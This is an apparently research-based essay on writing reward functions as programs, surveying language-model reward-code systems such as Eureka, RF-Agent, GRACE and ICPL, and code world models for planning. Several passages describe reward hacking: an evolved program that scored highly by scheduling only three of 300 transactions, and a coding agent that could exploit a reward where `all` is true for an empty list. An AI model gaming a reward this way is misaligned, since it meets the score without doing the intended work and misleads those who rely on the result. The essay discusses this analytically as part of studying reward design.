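The repair undermines the money pump argument if outcomes can include any detail of the past. The diner who pays to trade pizza slices in a circle can say that onion after pineapple is a different meal from onion after mushroom, and then the diner's preferences violate no axiom. To keep the argument, we have to specify which details of the past can distinguish one outcome from another.

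A reward program is a good way to express boredom. For example, a program could give a reward of 1/(1 + n) for a new cat drawing when the folder already holds n of them. The first drawing earns one point, the second half a point, and the hundredth a hundredth of a point. Anyone who reads the program can see that the reward depends on the number of drawings, not on the order of a dealer's offers. Pressman's claim holds only as a claim about description. A utility function over histories can represent boredom in principle, but someone has to write the function down, and a program can do this briefly enough to check.

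### The form of a goal and its meaning

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, separate these issues with a distinction from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. On their account, a reward function is the form of a goal, and its meaning is the ranking of policies it produces. The caption program and the four-state machine are thus two forms of one goal, the first quicker for a person to read and the second more useful to a planner.

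Changing the form of a goal can accidentally change its meaning. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours sets a daily goal of beating the previous day's time. If the runner is rewarded for improving but not penalized for getting slower, the best strategy is to alternate between the two. A program that rewards each row added to a dataset has the same flaw, because the agent can delete rows and add them again. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The additional reward should equal the change in some measure of progress, with the later value discounted, so that losing a row cancels the reward for adding it.

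Combining goals can also give a different result from combining behaviours. Abel and Ho describe a rat that might want a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece on its left, or the big piece and a small pink piece on its right. The best route for each goal bends to one side. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight up the middle to the big piece, missing both small ones. If the rat combines the goals before planning, it finds a route that collects all three pieces.

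An agent that plans with reward programs has an advantage over one that has only learned policies, because it can join a licence check to a check for captions and then search for a plan that passes both, even if neither of its earlier plans would. It has to join the checks with "and", so that a dataset that passes only one of them scores 0. If it adds their scores instead, that dataset gets half the maximum score, and the planner may accept it.

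In Abel and Ho's comparison of goal languages, reward programs can express more than Markov rewards, including conditions about time and combinations of simpler goals. But Markov rewards support dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Abel and Ho slightly overstate the case against Markov rewards when they summarise the 2021 theorem as applying to every finite environment, because in an environment with one state and two actions, a Markov reward can express any choice of acceptable policies.

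### Games in a child's bedroom

The caption goal is artificial, so we can't learn from it whether people often want things that call for a program. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*. They built a simulated 3D room like a child's bedroom, with balls, blocks and other objects, and asked people to explore it online and invent a single-player game with a score. They collected 98 games.

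The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language based on one that computer scientists use for planning problems. Every program has preferences, which describe what the player should do, and a scoring rule. Some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. The language includes conditions on objects, such as a ball being in a bin, and words for order in time, such as "then" and "until". In one participant's game, the player must throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A program that checked only the block's final position couldn't detect whether the player had followed those rules.

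The programs shared many parts. Davidson and colleagues found 126 different structures when they ignored which objects were involved. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of all uses, while half of the structures appeared only once. People also drew on common sense about physics, proposing goals that involved throwing balls or stacking blocks but never stacking balls. Both patterns support the idea that people build new goals largely from familiar pieces, as a program generator must also do.

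The researchers then built a generator that invented games without a language model. It scored each program's fitness as a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the program's size and whether any of its conditions were redundant. To learn the weights, the researchers replaced random parts of the real games' programs and trained the score to separate the originals from the damaged copies. An evolutionary search then repeatedly altered programs and kept the fittest one of each type, to produce a wide variety of games.

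Of the 2,000 games in the final collection, 1,889 had a higher fitness score than the lowest-scoring human game, and 1,000 beat the median human game. These figures mainly show that the search worked, because the generator was optimising the same score. The better evidence comes from 100 new participants, who rated games on seven qualities without knowing where they came from. Each participant saw three human games, three generated games of a type that people had also invented, and three of a type that nobody had. The researchers collected 892 sets of ratings.

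| Generated games | Compared with human games |
|---|---|
| Same type as a human game | No significant difference on any of the seven qualities |
| New type | Harder to understand, less fun to play, less fun to watch and less human-like |

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the games in the first row were as good as human-made ones. But the same raters noticed problems with the new types, so the test could detect some differences. Raters also tended to find games with higher fitness scores more fun and more human-like.

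One failed generated game combines throwing golf balls with placing blocks. Each part makes sense, but together they don't form a coherent game. Another multiplies the player's successes by 0.4 for no apparent reason. The language can express sensible and arbitrary goals equally well, so it doesn't help the generator distinguish them.

The study shows that short programs can capture much of what people want when they invent a game. The test was favourable because the researchers asked for games with scores, and programs are naturally suited to keeping score. The researchers also acknowledge that their translations probably lost something. Many things that clients want from a dataset are harder to score than whether a ball landed in a bin.

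### What the record leaves out

A reward program must give the same score to any two situations that give it the same input. For example, a program that reads only the files cannot distinguish a true "CC0" label from a false one. To do so, it would need another source of information, such as a reply from the artists.

Reward machines make this dependence explicit. *Counting Reward Automata* explains that a machine receives events, such as "the agent has written a French caption", from a separate labelling function rather than observing the world directly. A machine can easily require the drawings to be funny before the agent publishes them, as long as some other part of the system can detect that a drawing is funny. A Python program can hide the same dependence in a function called `is_funny`, whose name suggests that it can detect funny drawings even if it can't.

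Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who sees more than the agent does. The designer can calculate rewards from those additional observations and send the agent only the resulting numbers. That works when someone else supplies the reward, but an agent that writes its own reward programs can use only what it can read or find out.

Some preferences concern what an agent would do in situations that never arise. A client may want an agent that would refuse a bribe, but if nobody offers one, an honest agent and a corrupt one can leave identical histories. Abel and colleagues give a two-state example in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that a goal concerns only what actually happens. A reward program could account for them if it read the agent's policy as well as its history, or if it tested the agent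 by staging a bribe offer.

### Utility over complete worlds

An agent can also score its model of the world, which includes things it infers but can't observe. The extreme version is a utility function that a computer can evaluate on complete descriptions of the world. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, has argued against representing preferences this way.

Part of his objection is about what such a description would contain. If it lists the positions of elementary particles, an agent that cares only about people or drawings has to change the form of its preferences whenever its understanding of physics changes. A critic replied that the description can use whatever concepts the preferences need. An agent can care about drawings from the start and later learn that they consist of particles, which improves its predictions without changing what it wants. This reply is a good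 defence of utility functions, and it also applies to reward programs, which already refer to rows and licences.

Demski's other objection is that some utility functions cannot be computed. For example, suppose an agent could push a button on any day from now on, and its utility function gives 1 to every world in which it eventually does so and 0 to the world in which it never does. No program can compute this function from a complete history. The program would have to stop reading after some number of days, say 1,000, to give 0 to the endless history without a push. It would then also give 0 to a history in which the first push comes on day 1,001.

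Demski prefers a framework developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent attaches probabilities and values directly to statements such as "I eventually push the button", without needing to evaluate any complete world. Suppose the agent believes it has a 10% chance of never pushing the button, and otherwise has an even chance of pushing it each day until it does. The value of its situation is 0.9. If five days pass without a push, the probability that it never will rises to about 78%, and the value falls to 0.22. These values are easy to calculate, even though the underlying utility function is impossible to compute.

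The critic answered that the sums are easy only because the example has easy probabilities. If someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down when that program halts, no computer can calculate the chance that the button ever goes down, so Jeffrey and Bolker's framework has the same problem. The critic also doubted that anyone needs such utility functions, because they can leave an agent without a best plan. If pushing the button on day n is worth 2 − 1/n, it is always better to wait one more day, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Demski replied that he wanted to cover as many reasonable preferences as possible, in case some human preferences are like this. He also conceded that he had shown only a plausible alternative to one particular view that uses utility functions.

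Demski's argument applies to reward programs as much as to a fixed utility function, since a program has to return its score after a finite amount of work. But a program that gives rewards along the way can represent the utility function that no program could compute by scoring complete worlds. It gives a reward of 1 on the day the agent first pushes the button and 0 on every other day. Without discounting, the total is 1 if the agent ever pushes the button and 0 if it never does. *Highly Incremental* (2026) studies a similar case, in which a program collects a reward only when it finishes. However, an agent that has received no reward so far can't tell from its score whether the reward is late or will never come. A client who wants the dataset by Friday can avoid this problem by putting the deadline in the program.

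## Whether language models write the reward that was asked for

If a client wants the dataset by Friday, the reward includes that deadline only if the language model writes it into the program. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments on reward code written by language models, mostly for simulated robots, with impressive headline results. But most of these experiments measure how well a reward trains a policy, and a reward can train a policy well without matching what anyone wanted.

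A sparse reward can match a person's wishes perfectly and still come too rarely for an agent to learn from it. Researchers call the addition of intermediate rewards "shaping". If experimenters give a language model a measure of success and ask it for a dense reward, they are mainly testing shaping. To test whether the model understood the request, they would have to withhold that measure or let the person who made the request judge the result.

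### Reward code from a sentence

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a one-sentence goal, such as pushing a chair to a marked position, and a short description, written as Python classes, of the robot and its surroundings. GPT-4 then wrote code for a dense reward. The system ran the code, returned any error message to GPT-4 and tried again, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. A standard algorithm then trained a policy on the reward in simulation.

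On 13 of 17 tasks in which a robot handles objects, policies trained on GPT-4's rewards did about as well as policies trained on experts' rewards, or better. The researchers had tuned the training settings for the experts' rewards, which if anything put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. GPT-4 also wrote rewards for six movements that had no expert reward, including a back flip for a one-legged robot. The researchers watched 100 runs of each movement and judged 94% to 100% of them successful.

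One of the six movements was lying down, which was tested on a four-legged robot called Ant. The reported success rate was 98%, but a figure like that depends on whether the judge requires the robot to face a particular way. In a separate trial of the same instruction, the robot lay down the opposite way up from what the user wanted. The user said which way the torso should face, GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the new policy got it right.

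Feedback also fixed rewards that had failed completely. When the robot had to stack one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, but only if GPT-4 had started from an expert's reward for a similar task. Without that example, the first draft was worse and the comments helped less. The researchers acted as the user and looked only at videos and learning curves.

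### Eureka's loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the user's comments with an automatic search. It works as follows:

1. The system gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The source code shows which variables a reward could use, such as the positions of the fingertips.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Some crash, but at least one in the first batch ran in every environment the researchers tried.
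3. A standard algorithm trains a separate policy on each program that runs.
4. A fitness function scores each policy on the real task, for example by how fast the robot runs. The people who built the benchmark wrote this function.
5. The system writes a "reflection" on the best program, which lists its fitness score and the value of each part of the reward at intervals during training.
6. GPT-4 reads the best program and the reflection, then writes 16 new programs.

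The loop has five rounds, and the researchers ran it five times for each task. This produced 400 reward programs per task, and they had to train a policy for each one that executed.

The reflection matters because a single score doesn't show what to change. For example, a reward for a running robot might add points for speed and subtract points for leaning. If the points for speed climb from 0.2 to 4 during training while the penalty stays near 0.001, these values show that the penalty is too small to have any effect, and GPT-4 can increase it.

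Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. They compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, and with those from Language to Rewards, an earlier system in which a model fills in templates. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in the other. It improved on the human rewards by 52% on average. With training in two stages, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen, which human-written rewards had not achieved.

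The human baseline was easier to beat than it sounds. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal. The human designers also did not have 400 attempts with automatic feedback on each. When Eureka started from a human reward, the result beat both that reward and the ordinary version of Eureka. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

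These results show that GPT-4 could shape a reward for a goal that someone had already defined. Ma and colleagues define the problem as finding a reward that is easier to learn from than the true one, while using the true one to check progress. The program that scores highest on the fitness function wins each round, so if GPT-4 misread the task description, the programs based on that misreading would score badly and be discarded.

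### More elaborate searches

Later systems mostly changed how the search uses its past attempts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, objected that Eureka keeps only the best program from each batch, so a promising idea with a poor first score disappears. Their system stores every program in a tree, with the reasoning behind it, its score and its training record. To decide which branch to extend, it gives each one a priority:

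priority = value + λ × ( √(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + v )

The value reflects the best scores found along the branch, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. N is the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to this branch. The square root is larger for branches with fewer visits. After 20 visits to the parent, it is about 0.78 for a branch with ten visits and 1.74 for a branch with two. The term v is the language model's estimate of whether the reward could produce an expert policy, which helps when every early program scores close to zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so the search shifts from exploration to refinement.

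After choosing a branch, the system prompts the language model to do one of five things: alter the structure of the reward, adjust its weights, borrow parts from high-scoring programs, reason about the sequence of changes that led to this point, or write a deliberately different reward.

In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one model three sets of instructions. An "Explorer" tries unusual rewards, a "Guardian" makes cautious repairs and an "Evolver" combines parts of good reward programs. All three work from a pool of the five current best programs. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 programs in the second round and none in the last. In one task, every program in the first round scored zero, and the Explorer wrote the first one that worked.

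Both papers report an average score, where 0 matches training directly on the fitness function and 1 matches training on the human reward. One task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, strongly affects these averages. The human reward scored only 0.11 or 0.12 on it, so a system that scores 1.00 counts as eight times better than the human reward. The last column below gives the averages without that task.

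| Experiment | System | Average on all tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o, 7 tasks | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max, 6 tasks | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The systems stay in the same order, but the gaps are much smaller. The systems differed more with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, with which RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka 0.63, so careful search seems to make up for some of a model's weakness. Gao and colleagues also tested ten two-handed tasks, with 512 programs per system. RF-Agent roughly equalled the human rewards on tasks where those worked well and beat them on tasks where they worked badly.

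R2E's lead depends partly on its settings. Chang and colleagues tried several pool sizes on tasks that also appear in their main comparison, and used the best-performing size. When the pool holds eight programs instead of five, R2E's score on the Ant running task falls from 7.26 to 6.78, just above RF-Agent's 6.72. On the cabinet task, it falls from 1.00 to 0.74, below RF-Agent's 0.82.

Like Eureka, both systems choose among programs using the benchmark's own measure. They are better at finding rewards that score well on a known goal, and their results give little evidence of whether a model can work out the goal.

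### New tasks and missing information

A model may also do well on a benchmark because its training data included the answers. Ma and colleagues note that their two benchmarks came out around or after GPT-4's training cutoff in September 2021, which makes this less likely for GPT-4. The argument is weaker for GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max, whose training data could include the human-written rewards for the same tasks.

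*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) introduces five new tasks: three puzzles on a grid, a four-legged robot that must stay up when pushed, and a robot arm that must follow a moving point. Its system, LIMEN, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write two programs together, one that computes the reward and one that determines what the agent observes. The system keeps the best pair for each combination of observation size and reward length, so that the search isn't dominated by one design. It tests 30 pairs, training three policies on almost every pair that passes basic checks.

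The combined search reached success rates of 99%, 99% and 85% on the puzzles, 45% with the arm and 48% with the robot that gets pushed. A search over rewards alone reached 19% on the medium puzzle and 1% on the hard one. (A later passage in the paper gives 2% and 4%.) The reward for the medium puzzle included sensible bonuses for completing each stage, and the search over observations alone solved the same puzzle 99% of the time. The policy had failed because the agent's default view of the grid didn't show clearly how the objects related to each other, so a good reward can get a low fitness score.

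The pattern was reversed with the arm. New rewards alone reached a 70% success rate, better than the combined search, while new observations with the original sparse reward never succeeded. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the combined search gave the arm more observations than it could use.

In one example, training results led to a better reward. An early program for the robot that gets pushed gave points for staying in position only when the robot was upright, so a toppling robot got no points for stepping back into place. A later program removed that condition. This change, together with some new observations, raised the success rate from 32% to 55%.

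The same experiment shows why researchers need to retest the winner of a search, since the best of 30 noisy results tends to be a lucky one. During the search, the best pair for the arm succeeded 67% of the time over three training runs. When the researchers used that pair to train ten new policies for the same number of steps, the success rate fell to 45%. For the robot that gets pushed, the success rate fell from 55% to 48%.

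*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways to get a reward from a language model in web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and robot control. The model could write code, give a score directly, compare pairs of observations, or supply an internal representation to compare with the goal. Only the comparison method, in which a neural network learns a reward from the model's choices, worked in all four domains. How well reward code worked depended heavily on whether the environment supplied named quantities the code could use, such as an object's position, and some environments supply very few.

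Klissarov and colleagues also tested whether the models understood how these environments work. The models did poorly when asked to pick the real next observation from a pair, or the action that led to it. They could still recognise progress towards a goal, which may be why they were better at judging than at acting. A model that writes reward code must also predict which combination of conditions will lead an agent to the goal. The models tested are well behind those available in late 2026. Newer models probably write fewer rewards that crash or train badly, but the same limit on what a program can read still applies.

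### Revision or more attempts

The Eureka and LIMEN papers both credit much of their methods' success to feedback. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 programs did better than 32 programs written all at once. Jaswal and colleagues drew 30 independent programs for each of four tasks. On the medium puzzle, these succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, while the best program from the search reached 97%. Even the best of the 30 fell far short of the search's best program on every task, so the gap is not just a result of comparing an average with a maximum.

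Evolving programs takes more tokens than generating the same number independently. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and they determine what it costs to use. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 logged searches with three systems that evolve programs. A revised program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt has to include earlier programs and their results. An independent attempt took between 4,000 and 6,000. A comparison at equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

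With the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and system. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of arranging points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues conclude that a long series of improvements helps on some tasks, while on others a new attempt is nearly as good and uses far fewer tokens. They may slightly understate the value of evolution, because its scores were still rising when the comparison stopped.

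The token accounting reduced evolution's average lead from 9% to 7%. Checking the winning programs led to a bigger correction. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, the top program had scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. Once the researchers excluded programs that left transactions out, evolution's lead on that task fell to between 2% and 4%. Searches for reward programs are open to the same kind of reward hacking when they rely on a supplied measure of success.

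These were problems in mathematics and computer systems, where testing a program is fairly quick, whereas testing a reward program means training a policy. A full LIMEN search on a robot task took six or seven hours on a graphics processor, plus between $3 and $11 for the language model. Testing six times as many independent programs would take about 40 hours. When training takes up most of the budget, it is fairer to compare methods at equal numbers of training runs, and feedback did clearly better on that basis in LIMEN. Chang and colleagues' results point the same way. On all three tasks where they varied the budget, 40 programs over five rounds scored higher than 48 over three, though only barely on one.

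None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the written reflection, because a second round of programs also benefits from starting with the best of the first. In a cleaner test, Ma and colleagues kept the rounds but removed the detailed values from the reflection, leaving only the fitness score. Average performance on the first benchmark fell by 28.6%, with larger losses for more complicated robots. This is decent evidence that a model can use a diagnosis of what went wrong, but it doesn't show that reflection is worthwhile on an easy task, where a few more first drafts might do as well.

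### Working out the goal from demonstrations

In all the searches over reward code so far, a supplied measure determines what counts as success. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) gives each part of a reward an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the part's similarity to other reward code, in wording or in function. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure doubt about what people want. A familiar piece of code would get a low score even if it rewarded the wrong thing.

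Sapora and colleagues removed both the measure of success and the description of the task. Their system, GRACE, shows a language model some states from an expert's runs and some from a random policy's, and the model writes programs that should score the expert's states higher. The fitness of a program r is:

f(r) = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

D = eʳ / (eʳ + π)

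π is the probability that the current policy gives to the action taken. If π is 0.5, a reward of 3 makes D about 0.98 and a reward of −3 makes it about 0.09. A program therefore gets a high fitness if it gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others. The system sends examples of wrongly scored states to the language model, which revises the code. The system can also train a policy on the best program and add that policy's behaviour to the examples of what not to reward. This helps catch a policy that scores well without behaving like the expert.

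In BabyAI, a set of simple tasks in a grid of rooms, eight expert runs per task were enough for the search to find programs that separated the two kinds of state perfectly, including in runs it had not used. Sapora and colleagues then trained policies using these programs as rewards, and compared them with policies trained on the true reward and with GAIL, an older method that trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour. GAIL received 2,000 expert runs per task. The table gives success rates.

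| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Place an object between others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The researchers designed the two tasks marked "new", so the model can't have seen their rewards in training. We can learn little from the result for placing an object, because even the true reward hardly ever produced success. On the matching door, GRACE's reward did less than half as well as the true one, although it had sorted the states perfectly. The reward program may have contained a mistake that shows up only in situations outside the examples, or it may have described the right goal in a way that was hard to learn from.

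In another case, an early reward program for opening two doors described the goal correctly but was hard to learn from, and the agent got stuck partway. The researchers improved the shaping by asking the model to make the reward rise steadily over the course of an expert's run, and the agent then learned the task.

GRACE is the best evidence here that a language model can work out a goal that nobody stated, but the setup made the task easier. BabyAI ends a run as soon as the agent succeeds, and GRACE used only the last state of each expert run as a positive example. The model therefore had to describe what these final states had in common, without having to decide which of the expert's many actions mattered.

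The choice of negative examples also matters. For tasks in an Android phone's clock, the negative examples came from other applications, such as the calendar. A program that only checked whether the clock was open would reject all of them. The language model could also relabel unfinished clock screens as negative, which should help, but the result would then depend on the model's own interpretation of the user's goal.

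For simulated walking robots, the system needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. On some robots, its rewards worked nearly as well as the true ones. Compared with GAIL using 200 expert runs, they did worst on the humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble interpreting long lists of numbers.

### When people choose the winner

The most direct way to check a reward is to ask people about the behaviour it produces. Ma and colleagues did this for a humanoid robot that was learning to run. In one version, Eureka's fitness function selected the rewards as usual. In the other, a person watched the robot and described in words what should change. Ma and colleagues then showed videos of both results to 20 people unconnected with the project.

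| Who guided the search | Forward speed | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness function | 7.53 | 5 |
| Person | 5.58 | 15 |

The slower robot had a steadier and safer gait. Only 20 people took part, so the share of the wider public who would prefer it could be anywhere between about 53% and 89%, and the test covered only one robot doing one task. Even so, the reward that scored best on the supplied measure was not the one most people wanted. GPT-4's code correctly made the robot run fast, as the measure required, but the measure left out how running should look.

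In-context preference learning, or *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), uses people's choices to guide the search for a reward function. A language model writes six reward programs, and a policy is trained on each. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives the reward code for both, a record of how the parts of each reward changed during training, and a summary of how the favourites have differed from one round to the next. It writes six new programs, and the process runs for five rounds.

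Yu and colleagues count each comparison between two videos as one query. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49. Older methods train a neural network on people's comparisons from scratch. Yu and colleagues gave three of these methods up to 15,000 comparisons. They report that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer to do as well or better.

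For the main test, they simulated the person by picking the policies with the highest and lowest task scores. They also ran a version without feedback, in which the model wrote 30 programs independently. All the figures are the best of several runs.

| Task | Best older method | No feedback | ICPL, simulated choices | ICPL, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 9.36 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
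| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

In the column without feedback, where no comparisons guided the code, GPT-4's drafts equalled or beat the best older method on all four tasks. Most of the 30-fold saving therefore comes from what GPT-4 had already learned in training, and the person's choices add a smaller improvement. For example, the older methods have to learn from comparisons that running involves moving forward, while GPT-4 starts with that information.

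That improvement was even smaller with real people. Five volunteers gave feedback on five tasks, and the average gain over no feedback was about 18%. More than half of this average comes from a flying robot whose score moved from −0.041 to −0.018, a change much smaller than the spread between runs. The gains for the humanoid and the Allegro Hand were about 1%. These tasks have well-defined scores that the model could mostly meet without help, so the volunteers had little to correct.

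A harder request was for a humanoid robot to "jump like a real human", for which nobody had a formula. Early rewards produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. After people made more rounds of choices, the robot bent down and jumped with both legs. A clear majority of the volunteers who compared the results preferred the version with feedback. People's choices supplied part of the goal, because the reward the model wrote from the word "jump" worked but didn't distinguish a human jump from a hop.

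Some tasks are hard to judge by video. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it had followed them.

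## What happens when a planner searches against a generated reward

A planner can switch to a new reward program immediately, so an agent can write one whenever the situation changes, as Pressman proposes. This also leaves less time for anyone to notice a flaw in the program before the agent acts on it.

### Rewards for a robot that plans as it moves

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built an early system of this kind for simulated robots. A user typed an instruction, and GPT-4 turned it into a reward in two stages. It first filled in a template that described the movement in words, such as how high the robot's body should be. It then wrote code that set targets and weights for a fixed menu of reward terms. Each term measures the gap between some quantity and its target:

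reward = −(w₁ × gap₁ + w₂ × gap₂ + …)

If the target height is 0.6 metres and the weight on height is 5, a robot standing at 0.4 metres gets −1 from this term, and one at 0.7 metres gets −0.5.

The researchers didn't train a policy on these rewards. They used model predictive control, which repeats a short loop:

1. The controller uses a physics simulator to find a short sequence of actions with a high total reward.
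2. The robot carries out the start of the sequence.
3. The controller observes the new state and plans again from there.

Frequent replanning corrects small errors, because a robot that slips gets a new plan that starts from where it landed. The researchers tested the system on nine tasks for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a human-like hand. It reliably solved 90% of them, compared with 50% for an alternative in which the language model combined ready-made skills. The method also worked on a real arm.

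The form of the reward probably made it hard to exploit. Each term is highest when the robot matches a target value, so the planner gains nothing by raising the body to one metre if the target is lower. A reward for each extra centimetre would encourage it to do so. The planner also searched only a short way ahead, and in the 17 tasks it used the same physics simulator that modelled the robots. A person could watch the robot and ask for a correction straight away.

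### Writing the environment as code

There is no physics simulator for collecting drawings, so an agent with that job could prompt a language model to predict the result of each action it considers, or have the model write a program that makes the predictions. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared these options in a small simulated software project, where the score after 12 steps was the work shipped, minus bugs, minus half the technical debt.

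| How the agent chose actions | Score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps ahead, in the true environment's code | 7.5 | under 0.01 seconds |
| Three steps ahead, in generated code | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Simple rule, without looking ahead | 5.0 | under 0.01 seconds |
| At random | 3.8 | not reported |
| Two steps ahead, with a language model's predictions | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

The generated code matched the true environment exactly, so planning in it worked as well as planning in the true environment. Planning with the language model's own predictions did worse than acting at random, because false predictions steered the agent away from productive actions. This shows that looking ahead can do harm when the predictions are bad, although the test covered only one small environment, and the slow predictions limited the planner that used them to two steps.

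In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), the language model writes code for both the rules of the environment and the reward function. The code must reproduce every transition and reward that the agent has recorded, and it must imply that some plan reaches the goal. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key, and the agent has never received any reward. The second condition requires the model to invent a reward function under which some plan succeeds, perhaps one that rewards touching the key. The planner then finds a way to touch the key, and the agent tries it. If the agent gets no reward, the program no longer matches the record, and the language model rewrites the program.

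Tang and colleagues proved that this process must end. In a deterministic environment, an agent with a perfect planner reaches the goal within D × (K + 1) actions, as long as the true program is among those it could write. D is the most actions the agent could need to get from one state to another by the shortest route. K is the size of the largest set of independent observations, meaning that for each observation in the set, some program fits all the others but not that one. If D is 20 and K is 30, the limit is 620 actions. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent learned basic play from its first 50 actions, while standard reinforcement learning needed over a million. GPT-4 surely knew the game already, but a version of the agent that chose moves by reasoning in words solved only about 15% of basic levels.

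*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to two-player games, including games with hidden cards. The agent receives the rules in English and records of five games. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes code for the legal moves, the effect of each move and the rewards, then revises the code until it reproduces the recorded games or the budget runs out. The agent then chooses each move using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates 1,000 games from the current position and mostly tries the moves that look best.

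In nine of ten games, this agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. Four of the ten were new games the researchers had invented, so the model can't have memorised them. In the five games without hidden information, the agent played about as well as one that searched using the game's real code. The main failure was gin rummy, where the code still got more than a fifth of new transitions wrong after 500 calls to the language model. The agent stayed competitive in that game mostly because Gemini often forfeited.

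For some games, Lehrach and colleagues also had the model write functions that estimate how good an unfinished position is. These functions are close to the dense reward programs in Pressman's scheme, and nobody could test them against a correct answer. The researchers generated several and kept the one that won a tournament. The chosen functions helped in two games and made no difference in the others. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar interface, with payoffs in a separate function, and points out that search can begin without any training if the code gets the rules right.

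Stronger models may not need to keep such a program. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a coding agent on the 25 public games. The first kept its theory of the game in words, although it could still run small scripts. The second had to maintain the theory as a program, the third also had to simplify the program, and the fourth had to check it by replaying every recorded move. The fourth version came first with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sometimes narrowly and at a much higher cost. But with GPT-5.5, the version that used words beat the one that only had to write a program. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed every public level at its highest effort setting while keeping its theory only in words,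 and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The benefit in the main study seems to come from checking the code, although only the fourth version received templates.

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) removed the planner. They gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, an environment's source code, including its reward function, and had it write a policy as an ordinary program. The resulting policies matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on a range of benchmarks, with far less experience and sometimes with no trial and error. Access to the source code can also make flaws in a reward program easier to exploit. A search has to find the plan with two empty files by chance, while a coding agent can read the reward function and see that `all` returns true for an empty list.

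### Right almost everywhere

A program can pass many checks and still be wrong in the states the planner reaches. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) showed this with a small war game. When a game reaches its length limit, a tiebreak gives the win to the player with more material. Random play triggers this rule in only 2.5% of games, but the rule decides about half the games between competent players.

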